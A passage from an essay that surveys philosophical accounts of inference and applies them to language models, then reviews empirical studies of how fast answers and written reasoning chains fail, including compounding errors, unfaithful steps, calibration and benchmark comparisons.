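The division identifies a source of the flexibility that people usually expect from reasoning, because a general procedure can be applied to new subjects. But it doesn't define reasoning. A program that sorts addresses alphabetically uses a general procedure, yet few people would say that it reasons about addresses.

Human reasoners use both kinds of computation. People are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion, and they do better on the Wason selection task when it concerns underage drinking instead of letters and numbers. Lampinen and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in language models. If people reason despite these effects, then the same effects in a model can't by themselves show that it doesn't reason.

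Cameron Buckner (2019), who co-wrote that survey, proposed a still less demanding standard for inference in order to include animals. As Gottlieb and colleagues recount, lions don't usually hunt giraffes, which can kick, but lions in the Selous Game Reserve learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed is safe to attack. A lioness there judges that the scene resembles earlier successful hunts and acts on that judgment, without needing sentences or logical rules. If a storm has left the sand slightly too thin to trap the giraffe, her judgment is wrong, but she has still made an inference.

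Buckner regards inference as a refined form of association, so he rejects the sharp boundary that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum draw. But Millière and Buckner say that a language model would meet the lower bound only if general, structure-sensitive procedures guided its transitions. Repeating memorised input-output pairs would not be enough.

### Inference as a tendency to preserve truth

In the nineteenth century, Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that perception depends on unconscious inference. Kiefer (2017), in *Literal Perceptual Inference*, argues that on modern network models of perception, this is literally true. He starts from Gilbert Harman's view that to infer is to change one's beliefs so that they fit together better, while changing as little as possible. For Kiefer, such a change is rational because it tends to produce true outputs from true inputs, including in situations that don't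 actually arise.

His clearest example is a network that Hinton and Sejnowski described in 1983. Each unit represents a hypothesis and is either on ("true") or off ("false"). The probability that a unit is on is

p(on) = 1 / (1 + e^(−ΔE)), where ΔE = Σ w · s − θ

Here s is 1 for each neighbouring unit that is on and 0 for each that is off, w is the strength of the connection, and θ is the unit's threshold. Bayes' rule has the same form:

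P(h | e) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[log prior odds + log likelihood ratio]))

In the earlier disease example, the prior odds of 1:99 have a logarithm of −4.60. A positive test multiplies the odds by 10, which adds 2.30 and gives −2.30 (−2.29 before rounding). If the unit for "ill" has a threshold of 4.60 and a connection of 2.30 from the unit for "positive test", it will be on 9.2% of the time when the test is positive, which is the correct posterior.

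In a larger network, the units influence one another and settle into a state where the hypotheses fit the data and each other. Kiefer takes this settling to be the process that Harman described. The process requires only that each hypothesis can be true or false, not that it has a sentence-like internal structure.

The case for counting amortised inference as reasoning is weaker. The Helmholtz machine, a 1995 design by Hinton and colleagues, has a separate set of recognition connections that lead from the evidence to an explanation in a single pass. The machine doesn't settle on an explanation over repeated steps, and expectations at the higher levels don't influence the result. Kiefer concedes that it "arguably does not implement true coherence-maximizing inference". Training makes the machine's explanations fit together better, so much of what Harman called inference happens during training,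 before the machine receives the evidence it has to explain.

A defender of the Helmholtz machine could appeal to Kiefer's other criterion, since a well-trained recognition network tends to produce true outputs from true inputs. Kiefer's two criteria therefore give different results for this network, which computes its answer in a single pass, although they give the same result for the network that settles on its answer gradually. He also suspects that simple networks without feedback may not represent anything in the full sense, in which case they couldn't infer.

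On Kiefer's account, a process must be somewhat reliable to count as inference. One objection is that nobody could then reason badly. Kiefer replies that many apparent errors of reasoning are correct inferences about a misrepresented problem. Neglecting the base rate, for instance, gives the answer that Bayes' rule would give if the base rate were 50%. By this reasoning, the mapping that gave a 91% chance of illness in the general population inferred correctly, but about the wrong population.

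That reply makes it too easy to find reasoning behind a wrong answer. A mapping that applies Bayes' rule with a fixed prior of 50% reports 91% after a positive result, but so does a device that just prints "91%". An evaluator could tell them apart by changing the test's accuracy and checking whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, there is no reason to say that the system inferred its answer from a mistaken premise.

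*Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems* (Laukaityte and Colombo, 2025) gives the most permissive account. It defines inference as a "rationally evaluable transition" from input and current representations to an output representation, in the context of information relevant to an organism. The transition need not be conscious, linguistic or logical. Parts of a brain can infer in this sense, as can non-human organisms and "potentially certain artificial systems". The standard of evaluation is ecological, so a good inference may be quick, use few resources and serve the organism's goals in its surroundings.

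One objection is that this definition admits too much. A commenter on their summary wrote that if every system that turns inputs into outputs can infer, the difference between inference and mere causation disappears. The definition does exclude rain wetting a street, because no representations are involved. But a thermostat turns a temperature into a decision about heating, and people can judge how quickly and efficiently it does so. Whether it infers then depends almost entirely on whether its metal strip represents the temperature.

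Laukaityte and Colombo answer a related objection, that they confuse inference with association. They say that the two lie on a continuum. This is plausible and avoids the need for an exact boundary, but it also means we learn little from calling something an inference until someone says where on the continuum it lies.

### Four cases

Four systems show where the accounts differ. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now called Blockhead, that holds intelligent conversations by looking up replies in a database of every possible exchange. An image classifier maps pixels to labels such as "dog". Othello-GPT uses many local rules, some of which conflict, to work out the state of a game board. The circuit that Wu and colleagues found traces a variable through lines such as b = a and c = b to find its value.

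The table applies each account's conditions to these cases. For Shea's division, "yes" means that the computation is general, not that Shea calls it reasoning.

| Account | Lookup table | Image classifier | Local rules | Variable-tracking circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare inferential transition | No | No | No | Open |
| Shea: general computation | No | No | Mostly no | Yes |
| Buckner's lower bound | No | Perhaps | Probably | Yes |
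| Kiefer: truth-preserving change | Doubtful | Doubtful | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Rationally evaluable transition | Hard to exclude | Potentially | Unclear | Unclear |

The lookup table fails the three stricter accounts because each reply is a separate entry. Changing one leaves the others unchanged, so no rule or judgment of similarity connects them. Kiefer has more difficulty excluding the table, since one with no mistakes always turns true inputs into true outputs. He would have to say that its entries don't represent anything, perhaps because their arrangement doesn't mirror the structure of the world. On the most permissive account, people can evaluate the table's replies, and its enormous size would make it inefficient but wouldn't clearly disqualify it as a reasoner.

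Language models aren't lookup tables of this kind. Millière and Buckner note that models memorise some of their training text word for word, but also produce text that isn't in it, and can memorise only a limited amount.

The image classifier can't make a bare inferential transition because its input has no sentence-like structure, and recognising dogs is a standard example of a content-specific computation. It does better by Buckner's standard because it can classify a new photograph by its similarity to earlier ones. But the lioness also uses the setting to decide whether the same animal is dangerous or safe, and a simple classifier might not be that flexible. The classifier has difficulty meeting Kiefer's standard because information passes through it in only one direction.

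Othello-GPT's rules apply to particular arrangements of particular squares, so they are mostly content-specific. Together they still handle positions that weren't in its training data, and Buckner's lower bound allows for rules of thumb that work well in their own environment. Kiefer might also count the network's internal board as a genuine representation, because its structure corresponds to the real board and it affects the network's moves. But the network doesn't settle into a coherent view of the board before it moves.

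Millière and Buckner consider the variable-tracking circuit a clear case of a computation that isn't content-specific. They leave open whether it makes a bare inferential transition, which depends on whether its activations have sentence-like parts and whether its procedure is as robust as a built-in logical rule. Kiefer could accept that the circuit takes true statements about variables to true values, but the circuit also answers without settling.

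The two entries marked "unclear" in the last row are surprising. Under the most permissive account, whether a process counts as reasoning depends on its purpose as well as its form. The values of letters in an artificial program, or the squares of a board game, matter to no organism except the people who study them. A general rule for tracking variables may therefore be harder to classify as reasoning under this account than under some stricter ones.

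### Do language models only associate?

In *Why ChatGPT Doesn't Think* (2024), Stoljar and Zhang presented what they call an argument from rationality. Gottlieb and colleagues set it out like this:

1. If language models think, they are rational.
2. If language models think, they are not rational.
3. So language models do not think.

Stoljar and Zhang count a thinker as rational if most of its inferences go from premises to conclusions that those premises entail or support. They claim that a language model's premises could only be about statistical patterns of words. The probability of the word "bananas" doesn't support a conclusion about bananas, so a model that drew conclusions about the world would almost always infer badly. It might infer well about words, but then it would be thinking only about words. They add that if none of a system's beliefs ever supported another, it would be better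 to assume that the system isn't a thinker.

Gottlieb and colleagues reply that a bad inference is still an inference. A teacher who finds a wrong step in a pupil's work doesn't conclude that the pupil made no inference. Anything that infers is thinking, so a system that infers irrationally is thinking, and the claim that thinkers are rational is false.

This doesn't quite answer Stoljar and Zhang's argument. The teacher can recognise the pupil's wrong step as an attempt at reasoning because the pupil gets enough other steps right. Stoljar and Zhang were asking about a system that never infers correctly, and it's fair to doubt whether such a system makes inferences at all. Gottlieb and colleagues start with a system that already makes incorrect inferences, so their argument can't remove that doubt.

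The claim that a model's premises are only about words is easier to challenge. Millière and Buckner observe that the argument is much weaker if models can represent things outside language, and some philosophers argue that training can give them this ability. Experiments such as replacing Texas with California also show a model using a representation that works like a representation of a state. Whether that representation is about Texas or only about the word "Texas" depends on a theory of representation, so the experiments alone don't refute Stoljar and Zhang.

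Gottlieb and colleagues also argue that if language models think, they probably only associate. They distinguish associations from inferences by how a transition can change. Someone who once vomited after eating lutefisk may feel sick at the smell of it, and learning that the fish had been poisoned won't cure this. Associations respond to extinction, in which one thing repeatedly occurs without the other, and to counterconditioning, which attaches an opposite value to it. Inferences also respond to reasons. They conclude that a transition is probably an association if only extinction or counterconditioning can change it directly.

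They then consider how people change language models, and they regard further training on text as extinction. A model trained only on the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will stop continuing "sleep" with "furiously" after enough training on text in which other words follow "sleep". Training on human ratings is counterconditioning, because low scores make replies such as "that's a stupid question" less likely. Changing the setting that controls how randomly a program picks tokens doesn't count, because it doesn't target any particular transition.

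Gottlieb and colleagues admit that the last case, the prompt, is the hardest. Suppose the prompt says that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, and asks what goes with 4. A model can answer 9, apparently by finding the rule y = 2x + 1. They grant that this looks like real learning, and not much like associative learning.

They still deny that it is a response to reasons. They argue that a thinker can act on a reason only by believing it, and that a model's standing beliefs would have to be stored in its parameters, which stay fixed while it reads a prompt. So a prompt can't give the model a new belief, and therefore can't give it a reason. They also reject the idea that attention could make the change rational. On the account of attention they consider, directing attention is rational or irrational only if an inference controls it, and whether the model infers is the question at issue.

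The argument about beliefs relies on too strict a requirement. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count momentary judgments as thoughts, alongside standing beliefs, and a model could hold a momentary judgment in its activations. People also reason from suppositions they never come to believe, as Kiefer notes when he extends Harman's account to hypothetical reasoning. And someone who can't form new long-term memories can still follow an argument while reading or hearing it.

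Gottlieb and colleagues' criterion also gives the wrong result for the variable-tracking circuit. The circuit's trained parameters change only through more training, which they would classify as extinction or counterconditioning, and editing the program it reads changes the prompt rather than the parameters. The circuit would count as associative, although interventions show that it applies the same procedure to any variables. How trainers can change a rule is at best indirect evidence of what the rule is. Gottlieb and colleagues offer their criterion only as a practical test, and direct evidence about the mechanism should outweigh it.

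A better test would keep the parameters fixed and vary the quality of the evidence. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that someone who learns that bananas are really red, and that earlier yellow ones were part of a prank, will stop inferring that a banana is yellow. A tester could give a model this information in two prompts, one attributing it to a trustworthy source and the other to a known liar. Both prompts pair "banana" with "red", so if the model only associates the words, its answer should shift in both. If the model responds to evidence, its answer should shift much more with the trustworthy source, and conclusions that depend on that answer should also change, such as whether a banana would stand out in a bowl of tomatoes.

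The number pattern needs a similar control. A model could get 9 by adding 2 to the last answer, without using any rule that connects x to y. Asking for y when x is 40 would distinguish the two methods, since the rule gives 81 and adding 2 still gives 9.

### Reasoning as search

AI researchers need definitions that they can turn into tests. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026), a guide to evaluating language models, distinguishes reasoning from memorisation and from what it calls comprehension. Memorisation means retrieving text almost word for word, while comprehension means using learned associations that still hold when the text is rephrased. In one example, a model is asked where Sammy might go if he wanted to be where the people were. It can choose "populated areas" without any intermediate steps because the words are so closely related.

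Reasoning, in the guide, is a search for a connection between the concepts in the question and those in the answer, through intermediate concepts. For a question x, a simple search goes through the states

s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁), …, s_k = f_k(s_{k−1})

and stops at the first k for which H(x, s_k) = 1, where H is a test of whether the search has reached its goal. The state reached so far determines both which operation f comes next and when to stop. A procedure that always takes exactly five steps doesn't qualify, however good its answers are.

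One forward pass allows only a limited number of steps, so the guide recommends judging models by their written steps. But its claim that a single pass has no sequential steps is too strong, because Opus 4.5 did its arithmetic in order within one pass.

This definition doesn't fit anywhere in the order from strict to permissive. Concluding that the streets are wet from "it rained" and "if it rained, the streets are wet" takes one step and no search, but it is the standard example of a bare inferential transition. The guide also lists looking for a file on a computer as search under its formal definition, and a program can do that without anything most philosophers would call inference.

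In the guide, the classification also depends on what the system has seen before. Nwadike and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen only three school mathematics problems may have to reason through the fourth, whereas one that has seen 10,000 may solve the next using familiar patterns, which they compare to muscle memory. This is a sensible warning about tests, but experience alone can't show which process a model used, since even a practised mathematician may still search for a proof.

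They propose two measures that don't depend on the definition. Written steps are faithful if they reflect what the model relied on, so changing an important step should change the answer. They are valid if each step is correct by the rules of the subject and consistent with the other steps. A chain can have either property without the other, as Hong and colleagues' multiplications suggest.

A fast answer has no written steps to measure, so these tests can't give it credit for reasoning. Reasoning may still have taken place, and Nwadike and colleagues accept that it can be internal. They point out that the physicist Stephen Hawking reasoned just as well after he lost the ability to speak. They argue for using written steps because outside researchers usually can't examine the activations of commercial models.

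### Disagreements about words and about networks

Millière and Buckner conclude that the case for reasoning in language models is weak on accounts that require a thinker with attitudes of its own. On accounts that look at the form of the process, they find increasingly suggestive evidence that these models can meet the requirements "in principle, if not in practice". They warn that some of the dispute may arise because people use "reasoning" to mean different things.

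One way to identify a verbal disagreement is to ask whether it would remain if both sides accepted every experimental result. Everyone could agree on how the variable-tracking circuit works, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum might still refuse to call it inference if its activations lacked sentence-like parts, while Buckner did call it inference. Experiments also wouldn't settle whether a single logical step is reasoning or whether reasoning needs a search.

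Definitions can still be better or worse. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum intend theirs to pick out a real kind of mental process. Their theory predicts that when someone goes from "apples are red" to "apples are coloured", either the thought that red things are coloured plays a part, or extinction can weaken the transition. Finding many transitions that fit neither description would count against the theory. Laukaityte and Colombo defend their definition as useful to psychologists and biologists, a claim scientists could also dispute with evidence.

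Researchers disagree about the evidence on whether neural networks bind variables to values. Gottlieb and colleagues cite a 2023 paper as evidence that transformers don't, and treat this as a reason to doubt that language models have sentence-like representations. As evidence that transformers do, Millière and Buckner cite Wu and colleagues' circuit and Feng and Steinhardt's work on language models trained on ordinary text. Feng and Steinhardt found that, on certain tasks, these models attach the same abstract marker to a thing and to its properties, which keeps track of which properties belong to which thing. It is therefore hard to deny in general that transformers bind variables, although success on a few tasks doesn't show that they do so on every task.

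Researchers also disagree about the evidence for how far models go beyond familiar examples. Sceptics argue that models succeed by interpolation, which means handling cases close to those in training. On this view, models fail after trivial changes to a problem such as "Is a kilogram of metal heavier than a kilogram of feathers?" Most of the studies that Millière and Buckner cite for these failures are from 2023 and 2024, so they provide little evidence about the newest models. A model can also have an ability but fail a test of it for an unrelated reason, just as it can pass by recognising the question.

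Millière and Buckner report studies in which the validity of a model's written steps had surprisingly little to do with whether its answer was correct. In some experiments, models even did better after training on invalid or nonsensical steps. If the answers don't depend on what the steps mean, then the written text isn't the process to classify under any of these accounts, and researchers have to look at the activations instead.

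## How fast answers and derivations fail

Derivations and fast answers tend to go wrong in different ways. A valid derivation never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, but its conclusion can be false if one of its premises is. If a doctor applies Bayes' rule correctly but starts from the wrong base rate, checking her arithmetic won't reveal the mistake.

### Errors that build up

Most long derivations also risk a faulty step. Suppose that each of N steps has the same chance ε of being wrong, that errors are independent, and that the conclusion is right only if every step is. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the probability of success under these assumptions:

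(1 − ε)^N ≤ e^(−εN)

If each step of a derivation is right 99% of the time, a 50-step derivation is right throughout about 60% of the time, and a 500-step one less than 1% of the time. A small improvement in each step, to 99.9%, makes the 50-step derivation succeed 95% of the time.

The 60% figure assumes that errors at different steps are independent. If every derivation were either right at every step or wrong at every step, 99% would succeed. If no derivation contained more than one error, only 50% would succeed.

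*A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) uses a formula that doesn't assume independence:

P(success) = p₁ · p₂ · … · p_N

Here p_k is the probability that step k is right given that all earlier steps were right, which can differ from the average accuracy of the steps. Suppose 1% of all steps are wrong, but the step after a wrong one is also wrong half the time. Errors then come in clusters, and about 77% of 50-step derivations have no errors.

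Language models make more errors after they have already made some. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha and colleagues had models look up numbers in a dictionary and keep a running total. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, and errors already in the text caused further errors in both large and small models. Prompting the models to verify their work didn't fully remove this effect. Deleting older turns from the input helped, but that only works if no later step needs them.

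*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which summarises these results, adds that the effect of earlier errors disappeared when the models wrote a chain of thought. In its own experiments, models had to add 1 to a written counter at every step, and the counter stayed accurate where the running total had failed. The accuracy of a long derivation therefore depends on what each step requires as well as on the number of steps.

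The error rate may also rise with length before anything has gone wrong. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, gave models puzzles in which they had to find a series of operations that turns one arrangement into another. GPT-4o, an older model, solved 78% of puzzles that needed 10 operations, 34% of those that needed 30, and under 10% of those that needed more than 50. Guo and colleagues propose that the error rate starts at ε₀ and grows by a fixed amount c with each step, which gives

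P(m steps all correct) ≤ exp(−m · ε₀ − c · m(m + 1)/2)

If the error rate starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points per step, this bound falls to 50% after 22 steps. At a constant 2%, the chance of success would still be about 64%. Guo and colleagues fitted their formula to accuracy on whole puzzles and didn't measure the error rate at each step, so the evidence for this explanation is indirect.

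The remedy Guo and colleagues tested, letting models hand the exact operations to a program, is more convincing. With it, twelve models solved 76–94% of the puzzles, compared with 17–42% using a written chain of thought alone. Guo and colleagues limit their claim to tasks where a single wrong state ruins the result. They expect written steps to keep helping on ordinary word problems, which need few steps.

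### How correction changes the sum

All these calculations assume that an error stays in the derivation. If a check finds and repairs 90% of faulty steps, a 1% error rate per step falls to 0.1%, and the chance of completing 50 steps correctly rises from 60% to 95%.

But if the check also makes 1% of the correct steps wrong, the final error rate per step is about 1.1% and the chance of success is 58%, slightly worse than with no check.

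A network can learn to correct errors in its own intermediate results. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) describes a training method that randomly corrupts some of the values a network has computed so far. To do well, the network has to detect and correct the wrong values before it continues.

### Chaining learned rules

The steps of a derivation can be learned rules that are only mostly right. Most people can say at once that Aristotle didn't own a coffee machine, although nobody taught them this. In *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models*, Valiant (2026) takes this as a sign that people can reliably combine rules they learned separately, and asks what could justify trust in such combinations.

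His answer is Robust Logic, a system he first published in 2000. In his example, a rule learned from stories is roughly that if Bob insulted Joe and Sue likes Joe, then Sue will take revenge on Bob. A full rule lists several such grounds for revenge, because it has to predict both when revenge happens and when it doesn't. Testing the rule on examples gives an estimate of how often it is right.

Valiant says that if two rules are each 90% accurate, a conclusion that chains them can have a lower bound on its accuracy, such as 80%. Each rule fails in at most 10% of cases, so one or both fail in at most 20%, whether or not their failures are independent. By the same reasoning, the lower bound is 50% for a chain of 50 rules that are each 99% accurate, and zero for a chain of ten rules that are each 90% accurate.

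The guarantee requires the mix of cases to stay stable while the system applies its rules. This is hard to satisfy because the first rule adds to the description that the second rule works on. The guarantee also covers only average accuracy. If only 5% of cases need both rules, each rule could fail in all of them and still be 90% accurate overall.

Valiant writes that he knows of no comparable guarantee for current language models, which chain their conclusions as ordinary text. He proposes adding tokens that make relations explicit. In "Bob insulted Joe", one token would mark Bob as the one who insults and another Joe as the one insulted. The model would also output such tokens, so the relations it had found would carry over to the next forward pass.

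The proposal includes a proof that these tokens make a certain class of rules learnable, but no trained language model. The proof covers only scenes in which no relation occurs twice. If Sue likes Joe and Joan likes Bill, the tokens don't record who likes whom, and a rule could wrongly predict that Joan will take revenge on Bob.

### Sound steps and a wrong answer

A language model's final answer can fail to follow from the steps it wrote, even when those steps are correct. Asked whether the director of *Please Give* or the director of *Moonstruck* was born first, Qwen3-8B correctly wrote that Norman Jewison directed *Moonstruck* and was born in 1926, and that Nicole Holofcener directed *Please Give* and was born in 1960. It added that Jewison was born before Holofcener, but then answered "Please Give".

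Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, measured how often every step in a model's response is supported but the steps do not establish its answer to the question asked. They gave three open models 866 questions, along with all the evidence needed to answer them, and had people judge each step of the 2,598 responses. The failure occurred in 145 responses, or 7% of those in which every step was supported.

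In 69 of the 145 cases, the chain reached the right answer but the model gave a different one, as it did with the films. In 51, the chain addressed a different question. The other 25 ended before reaching an answer. The formula for compounding errors doesn't account for any of these failures, because it assumes that correct steps guarantee a correct conclusion.

Software that compares a response with the evidence also missed most of these 145 responses. Chu and colleagues tested three such checkers, each set to flag no more than 5% of good responses. The best checker caught 11% of the 145, but 41% of the responses that contained an unsupported step. A separate judge that compared the chain with the question caught 67% of the chains that pursued the wrong question, and another that compared the chain with the final answer caught 57% of the answers that didn't match the chain.

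Conversely, at least 200 correct answers came with a defective derivation, since the models gave 2,114 correct answers but only 1,914 responses had sound steps that established the answer. All three models are fairly small, so larger ones may make these mistakes less often.

### One step and no warning

A fast answer has no chain of written steps in which errors can build up. But it can be wrong without any outward sign where the network had little training, as the clinic-trained mapping was in the general population. Someone who tries to derive an answer to an unfamiliar problem may notice that a necessary fact is missing, but a network that assigns a probability to each option on a list will do so even if its training included no similar case.

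Errors in amortised inference tend to repeat. A network with fixed parameters gives the same probabilities each time it processes the same input, and it probably makes similar errors on similar inputs. A slip in arithmetic, by contrast, may not recur on a second attempt, so doing the sum twice can catch it.

A model may also be highly confident in wrong answers. On the System1-Arena benchmark, the open model Gemma-4-31B gave its chosen option a probability of at least 99.9% on 87% of questions. Its overall accuracy was 73.9%, so many of its near-certain answers must have been wrong.

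### System1-Arena

*System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 models on decisions with a fixed set of options, such as whether a message is phishing or whether a patch fixes a bug. The benchmark has 92,125 questions in 105 tasks, drawn from 268 public sources that also supplied the correct answers. The main comparison uses the 78,362 questions that ask for a judgment about a given input. The rest concern single actions by software agents, in games and in robotics.

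Each model had to give a probability for every option, but Chen and colleagues obtained these in three ways:

- Ten System-1 models, including the commercial model Jev, returned probabilities directly, without writing text.
- Seven closed language models, which outsiders can use but not inspect, wrote a number v for each option. A program divided each number by the total: p_k = v_k / Σ v_j.
- Thirteen open language models received a label for each option, such as A or B. A program read the logarithm z of the probability of each label at the place where the answer starts, then computed p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ e^(z_j).

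The table gives some of the results. The Brier score measures the error in the probabilities, so lower is better.

| Model | Reasoned first? | Source of probabilities | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes, at its lowest setting | Written numbers | 81.1% | 0.232 |
| GPT-6 Sol | No | Written numbers | 77.4% | 0.340 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Yes, up to 2,048 tokens | Answer token | 75.6% | 0.430 |
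| Gemma-4-31B | No | Answer token | 73.9% | 0.474 |
| Jev | No | Direct output | 72.6% | 0.349 |
| GPT-6 Luna | No | Written numbers | 71.2% | 0.461 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | No | Answer token | 70.2% | 0.391 |

Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate and cost $10.38 per 1,000 requests, over 70 times as much as GPT-6 Luna, a fast language model, and about 200 times as much as Jev. Jev typically answered in 0.3 seconds and Opus 5.5 in 2.3 seconds.

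The benefit of paying more for Opus 5.5 depends heavily on the task. Jev was within two percentage points of Opus 5.5 on retrieving and ranking documents, and slightly ahead on safety and moderation (86.7% against 86.2%). It was 16 to 18 points behind on code, structured data such as tables, and forecasting. Forecasting was hard for nearly every model, and Opus 5.5 reached only 61.6%.

Reasoning can improve a model's answers but worsen the probabilities it attaches to them. With up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy rose by 5.4 points and passed Jev's, but its average confidence in the option it chose rose much more, from 81.4% to 97.4%. This made it more overconfident than before, and its Brier score ended up worse than Jev's.

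Very short reasoning sometimes lowered accuracy. With 128 tokens, DiffusionGemma's accuracy fell from 69.7% to 56.3%. This is weak evidence about brief deliberation, because Chen and colleagues had each model write one long thought and cut it off at different points, without telling the model its limit. Using the same prompt with an empty thought lowered DiffusionGemma's accuracy by 13.5 points, about as much as the 128-token limit did. The drop probably came from forcing the model to answer when it was set to continue thinking.

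### Long tasks

Chen and colleagues also had models act in 127 simulated environments where reaching the goal took many decisions, including shopping on a website and fixing software. Gemma-4-31B succeeded most often, in 32.9% of attempts, compared with 17.4% for Jev. Four small System-1 models succeeded in at most 3.1%.

The small models' failures are more likely due to their size than to a general inability of fast models to plan. Open language models with fewer than 10 billion parameters also succeeded in under 6% of attempts. Two of the small System-1 models have a matching language model in the benchmark, and the success rates in each pair were within a percentage point of each other.

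Accuracy on single steps was a poor guide to success on long tasks. Three models each scored 67.8% on recorded single steps, but on long tasks Jev succeeded in 17.4% of attempts, the System-1 model Decision-2.0-Vega-27B in 26.5%, and the language model Qwen3.5-9B in 5.7%. Chen and colleagues suggest that errors may accumulate because a wrong action changes every later situation.

Jev and Vega left more than 13% of the single-step questions unanswered, which counted as wrong, whereas Qwen3.5-9B answered them all. Since their single-step scores were similar, Jev and Vega must have done better on the questions they answered. In the long tasks, they left almost no decisions unanswered.

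### Comparisons that change several things at once

Jev and Claude Opus 5.5 differ in their training and in how they supply probabilities, as well as in whether they reason, so the gap between them doesn't measure the benefit of reasoning. GPT-6 Sol scored 77.4% without reasoning, almost the same as Grok 4.7, which had to reason and averaged 765 tokens per request. The choice of model can evidently matter as much as whether it reasons. Opus 5.5 averaged only 132 output tokens, so its score isn't the limit of what deliberation can do.

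Neither Jev nor GPT-6 Luna reasoned before answering, so the comparison between them also isn't one between fast and deliberate thinking. Another problem with both calibration comparisons is that the numbers a model writes may differ from the probabilities it would assign to answer labels.

OpenAI's Decisions API allows a closer comparison because it uses GPT-6 Luna itself but returns probabilities directly, so only the interface differs. It was 2.6 points less accurate than Luna on the main questions but had a better Brier score, and it succeeded in 16.9% of long tasks, compared with 22.9% for Luna. More than half of the loss in accuracy came from four tasks about subjective judgments. This comparison again involves no reasoning.

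On long tasks, the only closed models Chen and colleagues tested were two versions of Luna without reasoning. They did not test Opus 5.5 or the other most accurate closed models, so the results can't show how much a leading model would gain from deliberating.

Studies of how long models think have a similar problem, because a correlation across different models doesn't show how longer reasoning affects any one of them. In *TuringSpace* (2026), ten models attempted interactive puzzles, and those that wrote more reasoning tended to succeed less often (r = −0.75). GPT-6 Astra, the strongest, used 319 reasoning tokens per attempt, while Kimi K3 used 24,015 and solved 32%. But raising the reasoning effort within each of four models helped some of them and not others.

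The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer, and that wrong answers often have longer chains of reasoning than correct ones. Difficulty could explain part of the second finding, since a hard question can cause both a long chain and a wrong answer.

### The same model with and without reasoning

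Experiments that change only the reasoning are more informative. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested four language models on the effects of 40 real policies. Some effects are what most people would expect, such as greater use of healthcare after public insurance expands. Others are counter-intuitive, such as the increase in lateness after daycare centres began fining parents who collected their children late.

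Each model answered every question ten times under each of five prompts, for a total of 8,000 trials. On questions that asked for the direction of an effect, prompting the models to think step by step raised accuracy by 26.7 percentage points for the obvious findings, but only 13.8 points for the counter-intuitive ones (from 70% to 83.8%). The paper calls this a paradox and suggests that the first written step often starts from the same intuition that produces the wrong answer.

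The title of He's paper overstates its results, since written reasoning helped in both groups. The test is also small, with questions about direction for only eight counter-intuitive findings. The best model, GPT-5.2, got 94.5% of these questions right across all prompts. Three people who checked He's classification agreed only moderately well.

Taking a majority vote over the ten attempts raised accuracy on the counter-intuitive questions about direction only from 69% to 71.9%, because the models usually made the same mistake each time. A derivation can therefore repeat its errors as regularly as a fast answer does. These mistakes came from a stable wrong belief about cause and effect, so they don't fit the simple formula for compounding errors, which assumes random slips.

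Reasoning can also change an answer without making a calculation more accurate. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) asked models to match words about careers and families with names such as Ben and Julia, and ran similar tests for 14 other stereotypes. A score of 1 means every match follows the stereotype, and 0 means there is no overall tendency.

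With reasoning switched on, Claude Opus 4.1's average score fell from 0.589 to 0.181. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score hardly changed (0.519 to 0.491), and neither did Llama 3.3 70B's when it was prompted to think step by step. Among OpenAI's models, the score fell from 0.413 for GPT-4.1 to 0.130 for o3, but these are different models.

Apsel and Jones then tested neutral words that usually appear near positive or negative words, such as "cause", which often precedes words like "damage". Reasoning did not reduce these associations, so it doesn't seem to suppress learned associations in general. It may instead let some models apply what they learned about stereotypes in safety training.

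Some errors persist even when a model reasons before answering. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how four models, including Claude Opus 4.5, judged sources that reported statistics. Replacing valid statistics with impossible ones barely changed the models' judgments, whether or not they reasoned first. Before they began to write, the models already preferred sources that sounded methodical.

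### Tasks where deliberation hurts

People who study strings of letters generated by a hidden set of rules can often tell whether a new string fits, but they do worse if they have to explain their judgments. According to Apsel and Jones, Ryan Liu and colleagues found that language models also do worse on such tasks when they reason in writing. A learned mapping may combine many weak clues, and a chain of thought may use only the few that are easy to put into words.

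How much reasoning harms accuracy depends on the model as well as the task. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on individual characters, reasoning made Qwen3.6-27B worse at recognising palindromes. Gemma4-31B did almost equally well with and without reasoning on the four tasks where its accuracy was already close to the maximum.

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that slow thinking hurt performance on complex questions about what people believe, while extra effort made no significant difference on simpler ones. This goes against the common assumption that harder questions always need more deliberation.

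A written chain can also reach the right answer and then depart from it. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) looks for where the correct answer first appears in a chain, then checks whether further reasoning changes it. A fast answer can't fail this way because it has no later steps.

### Altered problems

Another way to find where a method fails is to change a problem without changing what it requires. GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 test, did this with grade-school mathematics. Adding a single irrelevant clause, such as one about the colour of some pencils in a question about their price, reduced the accuracy of some models by up to 65%. Many people took this as evidence that language models match patterns rather than reason.

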